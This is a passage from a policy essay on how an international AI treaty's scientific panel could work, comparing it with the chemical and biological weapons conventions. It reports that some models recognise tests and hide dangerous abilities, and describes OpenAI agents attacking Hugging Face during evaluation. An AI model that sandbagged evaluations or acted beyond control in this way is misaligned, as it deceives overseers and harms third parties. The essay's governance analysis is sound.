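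Critics could object that the provisional change would let 17 scientists make law. The scientists could also be wrong, and 80 developers would then have spent three months on pointless tests. The change should therefore only be able to require declarations and tests, not let experts ban a product or shut down a company. Governments could cancel the change at any time, and it would lapse if they couldn't agree.

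That last feature handles delay better than the weapons conventions do. When governments fail to agree under the CWC, the old list stays in force, so any state that wants no change has a reason to stall. Here, stalling would not prevent the first 90 days of protection. Provisional controls have some precedent. Under the UN's 1961 drug convention, a commission of governments can apply them to a substance while the World Health Organization is still assessing it. But governments make that decision themselves, and the United States seems unlikely to let scientists make a similar one about AI soon.

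A weaker version would have only the first two consequences, the duty to reply and the special meeting. Governments would probably accept it more readily because it would not bind them to any result. It would still improve on the OPCW's arrangement, which doesn't require a reply. But it would not speed up a decision if governments met and disagreed.

### Knowledge that companies keep private

Chemists and biologists publish much of their work, so advisers to the weapons conventions can learn a great deal from journals. In AI, private companies accounted for 91% of notable models in 2025, and the UN panel found that government experts mainly see the safety data that developers choose to share. The companies also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release. A panel that relied on published research could miss the most important developments.

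The most dangerous chemical knowledge is also secret, as the OPCW's scientific advisory board found when it first looked into the Novichoks, so AI differs less from chemistry in this respect than it seems to. The precedent is not encouraging, because governments acted on the Novichoks only after one was used in an attempted murder.

Some governments can already get inside information. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess what it could do. But other countries don't get the same knowledge. The White House later decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An international panel could find that a member's government knew the answer to its question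 and wouldn't share it.

An agreement can create access to AI companies that doesn't exist today. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, and they still admit OPCW inspectors. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, a technical body could require tests and give governments a summary without giving them access to one another's models. A duty to report serious incidents would also help. The UN panel could study the Hugging Face breach because it had become public, but an agreement should not depend on incidents becoming public.

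Even with access to AI models, inspectors could not rely on tests alone. Some models can recognise a test, and the UN panel warns that they may then hide dangerous abilities, a problem that does not arise with nerve agents. Inspectors would also need to examine a model's internal workings and monitor its behaviour after release. The methods for this are still immature, so the experts might have to report that neither they nor the developer knew what a model could do.

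### Keeping up with the technology

Five-yearly reviews would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for the 20 months that advice might take under the BWC draft, the tasks would become between seven and 32 times as long. Over five years, even the slower rate would make them about 380 times as long. The trend may not hold, and the length of software tasks is only one measure of danger, but a finding could easily be out of date before governments discussed it.

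Scientists can work much faster than the 20 months in the BWC example. The UN panel reported on the Hugging Face breach in less than 12 weeks, and the OPCW's board prepared its 2018 advice on nerve agents in two months. Most of the 20 months is waiting time between meetings, so a treaty could avoid much of the delay by letting experts choose urgent topics and meet online.

Faster reviews tend to be less thorough. Tony Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The climate panel takes six to seven years over an assessment, partly because it reviews drafts so extensively, according to his article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But a finding that only triggers a 90-day testing requirement needs less proof than one used to justify a permanent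 rule. Experts could issue the quick finding first, then revise it before governments decided whether to keep the requirement.

Even a fast system would be too late for some discoveries. If a developer released a model's weights publicly, nobody could recall the copies four weeks later. The UN panel concludes that developers can do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of such models after release. The annex would therefore have to require tests before release and set its limits somewhat below the level that experts considered dangerous.

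### Who chooses the experts, and who employs them

Governments that nominate experts may choose people who will defend national policy. In the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations and some influence over how the panel worked, while richer countries strongly opposed any such role, according to Oweke. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford, proposed a compromise: a council of 40 states alongside a committee of experts. The General Assembly did not create the council.

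Its members instead became "experts on mission", a UN status under which they promise not to take instructions from any government. This formal independence did not win the trust of the United States, which complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer reported.

Members' employers can also create conflicts of interest. Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Without such people, the panel would know less about the newest systems, much as the OPCW's board would know less about nerve agents without its defence scientists. But these members may have to judge their employers' products. The panel's disclosure rule helps with this, though it would be safer to bar members from deciding on findings about their own companies.

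Experts can also make political choices even when no one pressures them. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's attempt at a neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. A treaty could avoid this problem by defining AI in its main text, which governments would have to agree on, and by placing duties on developers and operators rather than on "systems".

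The International AI Safety Report offers a good general model for a treaty body. Governments chose people to comment on the draft, but could not make the writers accept the comments. A treaty body could adopt the same rule and record its reasons for rejecting each comment. Letting experts adopt findings by a large majority would also help, because one government's nominee could then object to a finding but not block it.

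None of this would remove the political pressure, and the two-layer agreement would increase it. If a finding could impose costs on companies within a week, governments and industry would fight much harder over who sat on the panel, which is a good reason to keep the automatic consequences small. It might even be better to start with only a duty to reply, and add other consequences once governments had seen how the experts used their position.

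### Dangerous systems with lawful purposes

The general purpose criterion works less well for AI than for chemicals such as chlorine. A student, a hospital and an attacker can all use the same model, and inspectors can't use quantity to help judge what software is for, as they can with chemicals.

The other half of the ban, on systems that nobody can control, has a different problem, because control can be lost without anyone intending it. OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Evaluation is a lawful and arguably responsible purpose, so a rule based only on purpose would not have applied. Mirror bacteria pose the same difficulty for the BWC.

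A rule based on effect would cover such cases, but perhaps only after the harm had occurred, because a developer may sincerely believe that it can stop a system until it tries and fails. An agreement could instead reverse the burden of proof. Before running a system above a threshold in the annex, a developer would have to show that it could stop it. The experts would then judge whether the evidence was good enough, which is closer to how governments approve medicines than to how they ban weapons.

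It would still be hard to set the right threshold. Training computation is fairly easy to measure, but the 2031 example shows how quickly it can become a poor guide to what a system can do. The UN panel thinks evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. This would give a better picture of the danger but require far more tests, because a company can connect one model to thousands of different tools. An annex could use training computation to decide which developers must report, then use capability tests to decide what else those developers must do.

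An AI agreement could also grade systems by risk and require full inspections only for the highest grade, which might spare ordinary users. According to UNIDIR, RAND's Risk Index Observatory rates biological AI tools by risk so that governments can identify the most worrying ones without restricting all research. Governments would still disagree about military systems, whose purpose is often to do harm. The BWC and CWC could ban whole classes of weapons partly because many armies had come to doubt their value. Few armies have such doubts about AI, so a first agreement would probably have to cover loss of control and mass-casualty weapons and leave other military uses to separate talks.
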